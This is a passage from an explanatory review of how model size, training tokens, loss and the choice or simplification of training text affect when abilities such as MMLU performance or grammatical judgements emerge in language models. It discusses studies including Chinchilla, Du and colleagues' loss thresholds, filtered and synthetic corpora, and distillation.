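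We cannot tell from the formula what made up the difference. Meta used different text, a different tokeniser and a somewhat different architecture from OpenAI, and any of these could have helped. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) credit better filtering of the text as well as the larger number of tokens. The formula could also be inaccurate here, because it describes models trained on DeepMind's text, and 175 billion parameters is more than ten times the size of the largest model used to fit it.

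### Gopher against Chinchilla

DeepMind's own test is much less confounded. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70B parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens and compared it with the older Gopher, which has 280B parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The two models took about the same compute to train, have the same number of layers, and were trained on text from the same collection in slightly different proportions.

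| Test | Gopher (280B) | Chinchilla (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-Bench, 62 tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| TruthfulQA, no examples | 29.5% | 43.6% |
| TruthfulQA, 10 examples | 43.7% | 66.7% |

Gopher needed 280B parameters to beat chance on TruthfulQA. Chinchilla did far better at a quarter of that size with no more compute, and no one had chosen its training text to make it truthful. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that modelling the training text better can be enough to improve truthfulness substantially.

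Chinchilla also had a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) than Gopher, stored its parameters more precisely during training and used a slightly altered tokeniser. In tests on a 680M model, the first two changes together lowered the loss, so the extra tokens may not explain all of the improvement. Training on more tokens also makes it more likely that test questions appeared in the training data, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge. But gains on 51 of 57 MMLU subjects and 58 of 62 BIG-Bench tasks are hard to explain without the change in model size and number of tokens.

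Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics (32% against 37%) and formal logic. Some of these subtests have only about a hundred questions, so a difference of a few points could be noise. Two of the four BIG-Bench tasks on which Chinchilla did worse also concern logic or mathematical proof. This hints that size may help with such tasks in ways that more training tokens do not, but four such results out of 119 are too few to show it.

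### How far can extra tokens take a small model?

Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but this ratio doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now train small models well past this ratio to save on running costs. Index-1.9B is an extreme example.

The Chinchilla formula implies that this strategy has a limit. As *D* grows, the token term shrinks towards zero but the size term stays the same. With the refitted constants, a 1.7B model could not get below a loss of 2.11 however many tokens it was trained on, while GPT-3 gets 2.01. With the published constants, the 1.7B model could just match GPT-3, but only after more than 4,000 trillion tokens.

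Yet Qwen3 1.7B answered 57.2% of questions correctly on six MMLU tasks, compared with GPT-3's 43.9% on the full benchmark. Part of that lead may come from the choice of tasks or from leaked questions. If much of it is real, longer training on the kind of text DeepMind used in 2022 cannot fully explain it, and the developers must have changed something that either lowers the limit on loss or gives a model more ability at the same loss.

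This argument applies the formula far outside the range of the runs used to fit it, and there are signs that a different form would work better. *Skaling* (2026) tests a version in which the effects of size and tokens depend on each other. On one large set of runs, this version had about a third of the original's error when predicting models larger than those in the fit, but it was only slightly better for the most distant predictions. If the two effects are linked in this way, extra tokens help some sizes more than others. The exact limits above could therefore change, but any formula that keeps a separate penalty for limited size will still have a limit.

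The best ratio of tokens to parameters may also depend on the text. Researchers at DeepSeek, whose work Besiroglu and colleagues cite, found that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality text. But Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly the same division of compute between model size and tokens when they repeated one of their analyses on a public web collection and on computer code.

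### Do models with equal loss have equal abilities?

A low loss does not guarantee any particular ability. Because the loss is an average, two models could have the same loss while one predicts recipes better and the other predicts proofs better. Whether this happens in practice has to be tested.

Du and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, ran the most direct test. They kept the text, tokeniser and architecture the same and trained three models:

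| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 3T | 2,000 | 2.7 × 10²² |
| 6B | 3T | 500 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 32B | 2.5T | 78 | 4.8 × 10²³ |

They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 datasets. These covered six kinds of task, each in English and Chinese: recalling facts, choosing the likely continuation of a story, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exam questions, and math word problems. For each dataset, they plotted each checkpoint's score against its loss.

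When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, the three model sizes fell on a single curve. A small model late in training scored about the same as a large model with the same loss earlier in training. When they plotted the scores against compute, each size had its own curve on most tasks. Loss is therefore a better common measure of progress than compute, at least among models with the same training text and design.

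On eight datasets, the score rose steadily from the start of training, with correlations between score and loss of −0.96 to −0.99. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Three BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent also showed a clear turning point.

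Du and colleagues then trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. Each model had a learning-rate schedule matched to the length of its training run, which avoids the problem Hoffmann and colleagues found in the earlier work. The results again fell on shared curves. On the four difficult datasets, all 28 models stayed near chance.

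For early emergence, it matters which of the three main models reached a loss below 2.2. Du and colleagues do not list them, but they describe two of the sizes as indistinguishable on the fact-recall dataset TriviaQA at a loss of around 2.00. At least one of those two must be smaller than 32B. Since the 1.5B and 6B models were trained on the same number of tokens, it is safe to assume that the 6B model got at least that low. We can't tell from their text whether the 1.5B model also got below 2.2.

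The 6B result is strong evidence for the scale explanation. 6B models trained on up to 250 billion tokens stayed near chance on MMLU, but one trained on up to 3 trillion tokens of the same mixture rose above it. The architecture and tokeniser were also the same, and the only differences were the amount of training and a larger batch size (the number of examples in each training step). The longer training took at most 1.1 × 10²³ operations, about a third of what GPT-3 needed.

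Over 93% of the documents appeared just once in training, so the longer run gave the model far more distinct text as well as more practice. Part of its gain could come from the added content, such as facts that did not appear in the shorter runs. Separating the two effects would require a long run on a smaller, fixed collection.

### Is the threshold at 2.2 real?

Du and colleagues checked whether the threshold came from all-or-nothing scoring, which Schaeffer and colleagues had proposed as the cause of many jumps. On MMLU and C-Eval, they replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the right option. That probability also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose.

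The Brier score, by contrast, improved before the threshold as well as after it. The early improvement does not by itself support Schaeffer and colleagues, because a Brier score can improve without any knowledge of the answers. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A is right a quarter of the time, with an error of 0, and wrong three-quarters of the time, with an error of 1² + 1² = 2, so it averages 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, which is half the error, though it knows no more about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 shows knowledge, and the models did not score that low before the threshold.

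This is a good reply for multiple-choice tests, but it does not cover GSM8K. Du and colleagues scored GSM8K only by exact match, so the metric could still be creating the threshold there. GSM8K therefore supports the figure of 2.2 less strongly than the two exam benchmarks do.

It is also unclear why some tasks have a threshold and others do not. RACE, a reading test, has much the same multiple-choice format as MMLU, but its scores improved from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the four late tasks are more difficult. That is plausible, but they had no separate measure of difficulty, so their explanation can't be used to predict which other tasks would have a threshold.

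If the threshold is real, it changes what the sizes in the 2022 tables mean. Du and colleagues define emergent abilities by loss instead of size. Combining this with the Chinchilla formula, an ability with threshold *η* appears when

*E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* < *η*

For a given size, the number of tokens required is then

*D* > (*B* / (*η* − *E* − *A*/*N*^*α*))^(1/*β*)

as long as the expression in the inner brackets is positive. A smaller model needs more tokens, and below a certain size no number of tokens is enough. The size thresholds that Wei and colleagues found would be points on this boundary, at whatever number of tokens each developer happened to choose. If most developers choose more tokens, the apparent size threshold falls even though nothing about the ability has changed.

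One cannot put a loss of 2.2 into the Chinchilla formula to find the smallest model that could pass MMLU, because the loss depends on the text and the tokeniser. A tokeniser that cuts text into longer pieces leaves more to predict in each piece. Du and colleagues also say that losses from different training texts are not directly comparable.

They looked for support in two model families from other developers. On six tasks, LLaMA models of 7B to 65B mostly fell on shared curves of performance against loss, except for the 65B model during its first 10% of training. The Pythia models, an open family with saved checkpoints, mostly did too. But they could not use either family to test the threshold, because the largest Pythia model never beats chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta had not released LLaMA's intermediate checkpoints. The evidence for a threshold at a loss of 2.2 therefore comes from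 one training recipe.

### Changing the text changes what a loss is worth

Du and colleagues kept the text, tokeniser and architecture the same, so their results cannot show whether those inputs matter. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) varied them, using over 6,000 checkpoints from released models of up to 20 billion parameters and from the team's own models of up to 420 million.

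For each checkpoint they measured two kinds of loss. Validation loss is the loss on ordinary text the model did not train on. Test loss is the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. As training proceeds, both normally fall, and the checkpoints trace a curve:

*L*_test ≈ *K* × (*L*_val − *E*_val)^*κ* + *E*_test

*E*_val and *E*_test are the lowest losses that models trained on a given text could reach, and *K* and *κ* set the shape of the curve. The researchers then changed one input, such as the training text, and checked whether the new models followed the old curve. If they did, the input had not changed the relationship between validation loss and test performance.

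They measured the change as the area between the old curve and the new one:

| Input changed | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Training text | 0.22 |
| Architecture | 0.02 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Optimiser settings | 0.02 |
| Length of text the model can read at once | 0.02 |
| Tokeniser | 0.01 |

The result for size agrees with Du and colleagues. The result for text shows why their condition matters. Three of the models had the same Llama architecture, 417 million parameters and about 8 billion tokens of training, but different texts:

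| Training text | Average validation loss | Average test loss | Test loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| C4 (a filtered web crawl) | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |

The FineWeb-Edu and C4 models have the same validation loss, but the FineWeb-Edu model is much better on the benchmarks. The Pile model predicts ordinary text best of the three but does worse than the FineWeb-Edu model on the benchmarks. Du and colleagues suggest comparing models with different training texts by their loss on a shared public text, with a correction for vocabulary size. These results suggest that such a comparison would not be enough, because all three models were tested on the same validation texts.

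The table may overstate the FineWeb-Edu model's advantage in knowledge. About 70% of its advantage over the Pile model comes from MMLU, whose answers are normally single letters. Guessing evenly among four letters gives a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and all three models had higher losses than that. The FineWeb-Edu model may mainly have learned that a letter tends to follow an exam question. But it also did better on two sets of school science questions, by smaller margins, so the answer format probably doesn't explain its whole advantage.

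The small effect of architecture surprised the researchers because the two designs they compared, transformers (the design behind GPT and Llama) and Mamba, pass information along the text in quite different ways. FineWeb-Edu may be an exception. Mamba and Llama models trained on it reached the same loss on held-out FineWeb-Edu text, but the Mamba models had a test loss 0.16 to 0.18 lower at both sizes compared. Neither design was consistently ahead on the other two texts. The gap on FineWeb-Edu could be noise or a small interaction between architecture and text.

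Architecture can still affect how early abilities emerge, even when two designs follow the same curve. The shared curve means that equal validation loss brings roughly equal test loss, but one design may reach a given loss with far fewer parameters or much less compute. That design would bring abilities earlier, through lower loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues make this point when they advise developers to choose the architecture for training efficiency.

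Their study also provides little direct evidence about emergence. The models they trained themselves were tiny by 2025 standards, and some of their test curves come from models that never beat chance. One Mamba model, for example, stayed at chance on the harder science questions throughout training, although its loss on the correct answers kept falling. They showed that training text changes the relation between validation loss and test loss. It plausibly also changes the loss at which a model first beats chance, but that needs a separate test.

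### Equal loss and unequal abilities on the same text

Models with equal loss can also differ when they are trained on the same text. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) compares models of different sizes at equal loss, using artificial text produced by a simple grammar or by another language model. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity did better with larger models, by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% on three kinds of text. Accuracy on later tasks also kept rising after the loss had stopped improving. This suggests that a small model that matches a larger one in loss may still do worse when adapted to other tasks.

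Du and colleagues reply that these findings concern models close to the lowest loss the text allows, while large language models are usually far from it. They also note that such studies train the model further on each task, whereas they test with prompts alone. This is a reasonable defence of their curves, but it is weaker for a small model trained on 1,500 or 2,000 tokens per parameter. Such a model is much closer to the lowest loss it can reach at its size than the models of 2022 were, though its loss is still well above that of a perfect predictor.

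Newer work finds similar mismatches in ordinary language models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares five groups of models. Models within a group have the same family, size and number of training tokens, and differ only in weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters towards zero during training. Lower pre-training loss usually went with better results on later tasks, but in three of the groups, some models with lower loss did worse. In three groups, models with similar losses also performed differently.

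None of these experiments tests whether small and large models differ in ability at the same loss. The nearest evidence comes from looped models, which pass their input through the same layers several times and reason better than ordinary models at equal loss. For conventional models that share a design and training text, the best available evidence is still Du and colleagues' finding that performance on a task follows a single curve against loss, whatever the model's size. This implies that extra training can give a smaller model an ability, provided the model is large enough to reach the required loss.

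## Can better or simpler text bring abilities to smaller models?

Developers can simplify the language of training data, filter out less useful pages, add examples of something the data lacks, or include text that a larger model wrote. Studies often combine these changes, although each could help a small model for a different reason. Simplifying the language most directly tests the idea that small models fail because ordinary language is too much for them to learn.

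### Training on a child's vocabulary

The idea attracted attention in 2023 with TinyStories, a collection of short stories that OpenAI's models wrote using only words a three- or four-year-old would know. Its creators, Eldan and Li, found that models with fewer than 10 million parameters could write fluent, coherent stories after training on it. But the text came from much larger models and covered little besides children's stories.

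In *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models* (2024), Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues avoided the need for a larger model by selecting existing text. They took a list of 21,036 words from transcripts of adults talking to children. The team had used this method in *Honey, I Shrunk the Language* (2023), where they also removed nonsense such as "bababa" from the transcripts.

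They then filtered SlimPajama, a large cleaned collection of web pages, books and code. They kept passages of at least 32 tokens in which no more than 1.5% of the words were missing from the list, and ended a passage when it went over that limit. About 22 billion tokens remained. They trained two models on this text, one with 100M parameters and one with 165M, both using a version of the LLaMA architecture.

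The models took eight standard tests with no examples in the prompt. Each test had an ordinary version and a filtered version, which kept only the items written entirely in the listed words, digits and symbols. The comparison models were Pythia and OPT, two open model families trained on ordinary text.

| Model | Average on ordinary tests | Average on filtered tests |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified text, 165M | 0.56 | 0.64 |
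| Pythia 160M | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| OPT 350M | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| OPT 1.3B | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Guessing | 0.45 | 0.45 |

On the filtered tests, the 165M model beat Pythia 1B, which is six times its size and took about 80 times as much compute to train. Muckatira and colleagues conclude that simplifying the language lets abilities emerge in smaller models. However, the 165M model only matched OPT 350M on the filtered tests, and it was slightly worse than Pythia 160M on the ordinary tests.

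### A new ability or an easier problem?

The separate filtered scores make the lead over Pythia 1B look fragile:

| Filtered test | What it tests | Simplified text, 165M | Pythia 1B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | cause and effect | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences mean the same | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
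| MNLI | whether sentences agree, conflict or neither | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| SST-2 | positive or negative film reviews | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| PIQA | everyday physical problems | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| BLiMP | grammar | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| ARC-Easy | school science | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

The smaller model is ahead on only two tests, COPA and RTE. Without RTE, its average would be 0.62 and Pythia 1B's 0.63.

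Muckatira and colleagues do not say how many items each filtered test contains, but all eight filtered RTE scores they report match a whole number of correct answers out of 14, so the filter may have left only 14 RTE items. In that case, the 165M model got 11 right and Pythia 1B got 7. A model that guessed would get 11 or more right about 3% of the time, so with several models and eight tests, it is not very unlikely that at least one score this high would occur by chance.

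Two other tests provide little evidence about ability. On MNLI, every model stayed close to chance, including OPT 1.3B. In MRPC, about two-thirds of the sentence pairs have the same meaning, so a model that always answers yes scores about 0.67, as most of the models did.

The 165M model also gained nothing from worked examples, so it lacked the few-shot ability that made GPT-3 famous. Its average on seven of the filtered tests fell from 0.62 with no examples to 0.54 with four, while Pythia 1B's stayed around 0.60. Muckatira and colleagues think that few-shot learning needs a larger model even in simplified language.

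The paper's appendix contains a cleaner comparison. The team trained 18 pairs of models, from 1M to 165M parameters, on about 2.1 billion tokens each. Within a pair, one model learned from simplified text and the other from ordinary text, with the same size and training settings. The scores of the largest pair were:

| Test | Simplified text | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA, filtered | 0.653 | 0.565 |
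| PIQA, ordinary | 0.642 | 0.596 |
| ARC-Easy, filtered | 0.398 | 0.372 |
| ARC-Easy, ordinary | 0.330 | 0.370 |
| BLiMP, filtered | 0.794 | 0.768 |
| BLiMP, ordinary | 0.774 | 0.771 |

On ARC-Easy, the model trained on simplified text did better on questions in simple words but worse on the full test in 15 of the 18 pairs. Here the researchers seem to have made the problem easier, and the model did worse as a result on science questions that use other words. On PIQA, however, the model trained on simplified text did better on the full test in 16 of the 18 pairs, which is a real gain on ordinary questions at a fixed size and token count.

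It is less clear that simplicity caused the gain, because the filter also changed the mix of training text. Books made up 4% of the ordinary sample and 51% of the simplified one, while Wikipedia's share fell from 4% to about 0.1%. The additional books might improve results on everyday situations, and the loss of nearly all Wikipedia text might lower them on school science.

Most of the models trained on ordinary text predicted the simplified text less well than ordinary text. Researchers often report loss as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The 165M model trained on ordinary text had a perplexity of 29 on ordinary text and 34 on simplified text. Only models with fewer than 5 million parameters had a lower perplexity on the simplified text. The larger models may have done worse on it because their training data contained few books.

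*TinyHelen's First Curriculum* (2025) proposes avoiding this problem by revising the text to reduce its noise and vocabulary while keeping its mix of genres.

### The same content in simpler words

Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, separated wording from content more carefully. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite 2 billion tokens of educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu, one paragraph at a time, in shorter sentences and more common words. They dropped a paragraph from both versions if its rewrite was far too short or too long, so the two texts covered the same material.

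The simplified version had 1.71 billion tokens and about half as many distinct words as the original. Velasco and Roque trained models of six sizes, from 28M to 500M parameters, on each version. As the models got smaller, their perplexity rose much less on the simplified text than on the original, so simple text seems easier for a small model to predict.

Easier prediction did not make the models more capable overall. After fine-tuning on seven language-understanding tasks, models trained on the simplified and original text had similar average scores. Without fine-tuning, models trained on the simplified text did better on grammar tests, while those trained on the original did better on tests of world knowledge and of tracking objects in a story. Velasco and Roque suggest that coverage of knowledge may matter more than the complexity of the language.

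Some of the loss in world knowledge could come from details dropped in the rewriting. In one of the paper's examples, the original text has the writer sitting in an office, and the simplified version leaves the office out. By the paper's measure, 79% of the rewritten paragraphs stayed close to the original in meaning. The rest may have lost facts that a model would have needed for the tests.

The benefit for grammar is not consistent across studies either. *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (2023) found that T5 models trained on speech to children were generally better at finding the main verb of a sentence than those trained on Wikipedia, at every size and depth tested. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) reached the less favourable conclusion stated in its title. Simple language probably helps a small model with some grammatical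 skills, but the evidence that it improves ability more broadly is weak.

### What models learn from real families

Children learn to talk from 10 million to 100 million words, far fewer than language models normally get. If their success came mainly from the quality of the speech they hear, a model trained on that speech should also learn quickly. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) tested this with transcripts of videos recorded from the point of view of children aged 6 to 36 months in 20 English-speaking families.

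They trained one model on each family's transcripts, others on mixtures of families, and one on the whole collection of 2.8 million tokens. They used two architectures in two sizes each, ranging from 30M to 124M parameters, and repeated each run with five random seeds. They also removed test items containing words that did not appear in the transcripts.

The 124M model, which uses the GPT-2 architecture, gave these results:

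| Training text | Tokens | Grammar | Properties of concepts | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single family | 142,000 | 55.2% | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| Largest single family | 726,000 | 58.1% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families | 2.8M | 67.1% | 50.5% | 50.1% |

Guessing would score 50% on each test. Grammar scores rose clearly above chance, while world knowledge scores did not change. Feng and colleagues suggest that conversations at home may contain too little about the wider world, which agrees with Velasco and Roque's emphasis on coverage.

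They also trained models on 10 million to 200 million tokens of TinyDialogues, a set of GPT-4-generated conversations between children and adults. Performance on all four benchmarks improved steadily with this text, and the slopes differed significantly from those for the family transcripts in 12 of 16 comparisons. Feng and colleagues think the generated conversations may be richer and more varied. But even the smallest set of them was over three times as large as all the transcripts together, so the amount of text could explain part of the difference, and more real transcripts might also have given a steeper slope.

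Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families had scores that differed by several points. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that quality matters as well as quantity. Some of the variation could be chance, because the 124M model's grammar score for the largest family had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across random seeds. Averaging over five seeds reduces that to about 1.5 points, so at least some of the larger differences are probably real.

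The qualities responsible are harder to identify. Feng and colleagues measured 175 features of the transcripts and looked for those that predicted the models' scores. The strongest predictors included how well one word predicts the next, how varied the sequences of word types are, and how many words the text contains. With 175 features and only 25 training sets, some features would correlate with the scores by chance. Several of the best predictors also measure quantity rather than quality. Adding more families at a fixed number of tokens did not reliably help, so variety of speakers is not a sufficient explanation.

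### Filtering the web

Filtering discards pages that seem less useful for training but leaves the ordinary language of the rest unchanged. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results with 417M models already suggested that the choice of corpus matters at a fixed model size and token count, but those models were all too weak on MMLU to show when performance rises above chance.

The DataComp-LM project provided a better test in 2024. Its researchers trained 7B models with the same recipe on FineWeb-Edu and on their own filtered corpus, DCLM-Baseline, and measured accuracy on MMLU:

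| Corpus | After 140 billion tokens | After 280 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 26.3% | 37.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 38.3% | 50.8% |

After 140 billion tokens, the DCLM-Baseline model scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, while the FineWeb-Edu model was still roughly at chance. The FineWeb-Edu model needed twice as many tokens to reach a similar score. Changing the text therefore let a model of the same size gain the ability with about half the training compute.

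The 6B models trained by Du and colleagues stayed near chance on MMLU after up to 250 billion tokens, but a 7B model trained on 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline scored above chance. The two studies used different languages and tokenisers, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to filtering. Still, the number of tokens a model of this size needs to score above chance clearly isn't fixed.

Part of the advantage may be familiarity with the style of the test. The DataComp-LM filter used a small classifier that favours pages resembling instructions with answers, or clear explanations written for a general reader. A model that reads more of these pages may learn more facts and also learn sooner how to answer exam questions. This is still useful to someone who wants a model that answers questions, but it makes MMLU a worse measure of how much the model knows.

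Later filters have improved on this. NVIDIA reported in 2025 that 8B models trained on 1 trillion tokens of its Nemotron-CC corpus scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than models trained on DCLM-Baseline. Nemotron-CC also includes web pages rewritten by a language model, so the rewriting may have contributed to the gain. None of these comparisons establishes that a better filter lowers the smallest size at which a model can do MMLU. Testing that would require repeating the comparisons at several model sizes, partly because the best data mixture may depend on model size.

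### Adding the missing examples

A small model could also fail at a skill because its training text rarely demonstrates it. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, tested this possibility for grammar. They used BLiMP, which contains 67 sets of sentence pairs. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

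A 124M model with the GPT-2 architecture, trained on 20 passes through 100 million tokens of web text, averaged 75% on BLiMP but scored below 50% on nine of the sets. A score far below 50% means that the model systematically prefers the wrong sentence, presumably because it has learned some other pattern that usually works but gives the wrong answer in these cases.

More text did not reliably fix these errors. When Renduchintala and Bhatia trained the same architecture on up to 10 billion tokens, its score on the test set about the scope of "only" rose from 20.9% to 57.8%, but its scores on two other sets hardly changed. Even Llama-3 70B, trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scored close to chance on some of the sets.

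For each of the nine sets, they then had a 120B model write documents in many genres, each containing a sentence with the relevant construction. These documents replaced 1% of the training text, or 1 million tokens, and included about 3,000 sentences with that construction. The model size, total tokens and other settings stayed the same. As a control, they trained another model with 1% synthetic text that did not target any construction.

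| Construction | Web text only | With untargeted synthetic text | With targeted synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronoun moved to the front | 37.2% | 44.7% | 78.9% |
| Scope of "only" | 20.9% | 17.0% | 69.4% |
| Echo questions | 45.3% | 44.6% | 63.2% |
| Questions about part of a joined phrase | 46.5% | 40.7% | 62.4% |
| Questions about part of a subject clause | 40.4% | 31.3% | 52.2% |
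| Quantifiers with "there" | 23.4% | 12.6% | 51.8% |
| Words like "ever" in questions | 30.8% | 25.2% | 44.2% |
| "What" against "that" over a distance | 23.8% | 24.6% | 41.2% |
| Reflexive pronoun with another noun nearby | 49.0% | 50.4% | 46.0% |

The most striking result is in the top row, where the pairs are like "It's herself who Karen criticised" and the ungrammatical "It's herself who criticised Karen". After the targeted training, the 124M model got 78.9% of them right, compared with 49.6% for Llama-3 70B, which took roughly four million times as much compute to train.

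Very little text produced most of this gain. When Renduchintala and Bhatia replaced only 0.01% of the training text, or about 30 example sentences, the score was already 72.3%. The model saw each of those sentences 20 times, and the repetition may have mattered too.

The paper counts eight of the nine sets as improved, which is accurate but generous, because only four ended clearly above chance. Two reached about 52%, two improved but stayed below 50%, and accuracy fell slightly on the last. That set includes pairs like "The women who met Alice hurt themselves" and the ungrammatical "The women who met Alice hurt herself". Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest that the nearby noun misleads the model and that the model may need many more examples.

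The smaller gains are also somewhat uncertain. The untargeted text should have made little difference, yet it changed some scores by around 10 points. Adding more targeted text did not always raise the score either. For the scope of "only", the score was 41.9% with 0.01% targeted text, 31.0% with 0.1%, and 69.4% with 1%. The gains of around 40 points are too large to be explained by this kind of variation.

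This result does not show that the small model has better grammar than Llama-3 70B, which scores 84% on BLiMP as a whole. The added sentences came from the same templates that define the test sets, which is close to teaching to the test even if the exact test sentences did not appear in training. A fair comparison would also train Llama-3 on the same added sentences.

But the experiment does show that a 124M model with an ordinary architecture can learn several of these distinctions when its text contains enough examples, so fixing those failures required neither more parameters nor a new architecture. The result may not extend to skills such as arithmetic or multi-step reasoning, where the obstacle may be a lack of layers.

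### Text from larger models

The most ambitious attempts to improve small models use a larger model to write much of their training text. Microsoft's phi-1 was an early success. Gunasekar and colleagues (2023) trained this 1.3B-parameter model on about 6 billion tokens of filtered code and 1 billion tokens of programming textbooks and exercises that GPT-3.5 wrote. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, more than many much larger models did at the time.

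We can't tell from phi-1 how much of this came from filtering and how much from the textbooks, because the final model used both. Phi-1 also specialised in one programming language, so part of its advantage over larger general models came from having a narrower problem, as in Muckatira and colleagues' filtered tests.

Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce a larger "teacher". The student may learn from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each token or only from its written answers. Muckatira and colleagues cite an objection from Gudibande and colleagues (2023), who found that students trained on a teacher's answers copied its style but not its ability to reason. If that were generally true, distilled models would sound capable but fail tests with checkable answers.

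Mathematics is a good test of the objection. In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, helped only models with about 68B parameters or more. Muckatira and colleagues note that models below 10B parameters did worse with it.

In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned several existing models on about 800,000 answers prepared with its 671B-parameter R1 model. About three-quarters of these answers contained step-by-step reasoning. The smallest fine-tuned model had 1.5B parameters, about 1/45 of the 2022 threshold. It solved 28.9% of the problems in the 2024 AIME competition and 83.9% of a 500-problem sample from MATH, compared with 79.8% and 97.3% for R1. The small model could not have reached its scores on problems it had not seen by copying only the style of reasoning.

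There are two reasons not to treat this as a simple 45-fold fall in the threshold. The 2022 figure is for models that were only prompted, whereas DeepSeek trained its students to write long solutions before answering. The 1.5B student also started from a Qwen model that had already been trained extensively in mathematics. Training on DeepSeek's answers may have brought out skills the model already had, and some test problems may have leaked into its earlier training data.

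A comparison of two Qwen models with 32B parameters gives more direct evidence that the teacher's text matters. DeepSeek trained one with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers. It scored 47.0% on AIME. The other, which was trained on R1's answers, scored 72.6%. Training on R1's answers was therefore much more effective than that amount of reinforcement learning.

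Small models now routinely learn from larger ones. Qwen3 1.7B, the best performer in the Raspberry Pi test, is one of several small Qwen3 models that Alibaba trained partly by distillation from its larger ones. Its MMLU score is therefore not independent evidence about what a small model can learn from ordinary text.

### Is the teacher's scale hidden in the data?

One objection is that these small models succeed because a large model helped produce their training text. On this view, the ability still requires scale, but in the model that helped produce the text rather than in the student.

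The compute figures support the objection. Velasco and Roque used about 6 × 500 million parameters × 1.71 billion tokens = 5.1 × 10¹⁸ operations to train their 500M model on the simplified text. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so Llama 3.1 8B used roughly 2 × 8 billion × 3.7 billion = 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations to read the original text and write the simplified version. The rewriting alone took over ten times as much compute as training the student. Training Llama 3.1 8B itself on about 15 trillion tokens took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, more than twice GPT-3's total.

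Filtered corpora can also depend on a teacher model, even when people wrote the text. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected by a small classifier, which was trained to imitate Llama-3 70B's ratings of several hundred thousand pages for educational value. The 70B model's judgement therefore partly determined which pages were included.

If "early" means with less total compute, the objection is largely correct for a single student. When many developers reuse the same teacher or corpus, the compute per student falls, but this does not show that the ability could have appeared without the larger model.

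The objection is much weaker if "early" means at a smaller size. Once trained, the student runs without its teacher, so if a 1.5B model solves new competition problems, 1.5B parameters are enough to hold the necessary skill. This doesn't establish whether anyone could have found those parameter values without a teacher.

A teacher model's involvement is also not enough to produce an ability. Velasco and Roque's students learned from text that a larger model had rewritten throughout, yet they did no better overall. In Renduchintala and Bhatia's experiment, untargeted synthetic text mostly failed to help, while a similar amount of text with the right construction raised one score by over 40 points. The improvement came from the examples of that construction. For the reflexive pronoun moved to the front, about 30 sentences produced most of the gain, and a linguist could probably have written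 that many by hand.

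## Which statistical properties of text decide when an ability appears?

In Renduchintala and Bhatia's experiment, the model trained on each of about 30 useful sentences 20 times. The statistical properties of a text include how often something recurs, how rare its words are, and how much they cluster in one passage. Changing such properties can make an ability appear earlier in training, even when the subject matter and the amount of text stay the same.

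### Why attention sharpens suddenly

For each position in a text, an attention head assigns weights that add up to one across the tokens available to it. The next token often depends on only a few of them. In a long article about a chemist, for example, her name may be the only earlier word that helps predict her birthplace. A head has sparse attention when it concentrates its weight on the few relevant tokens.

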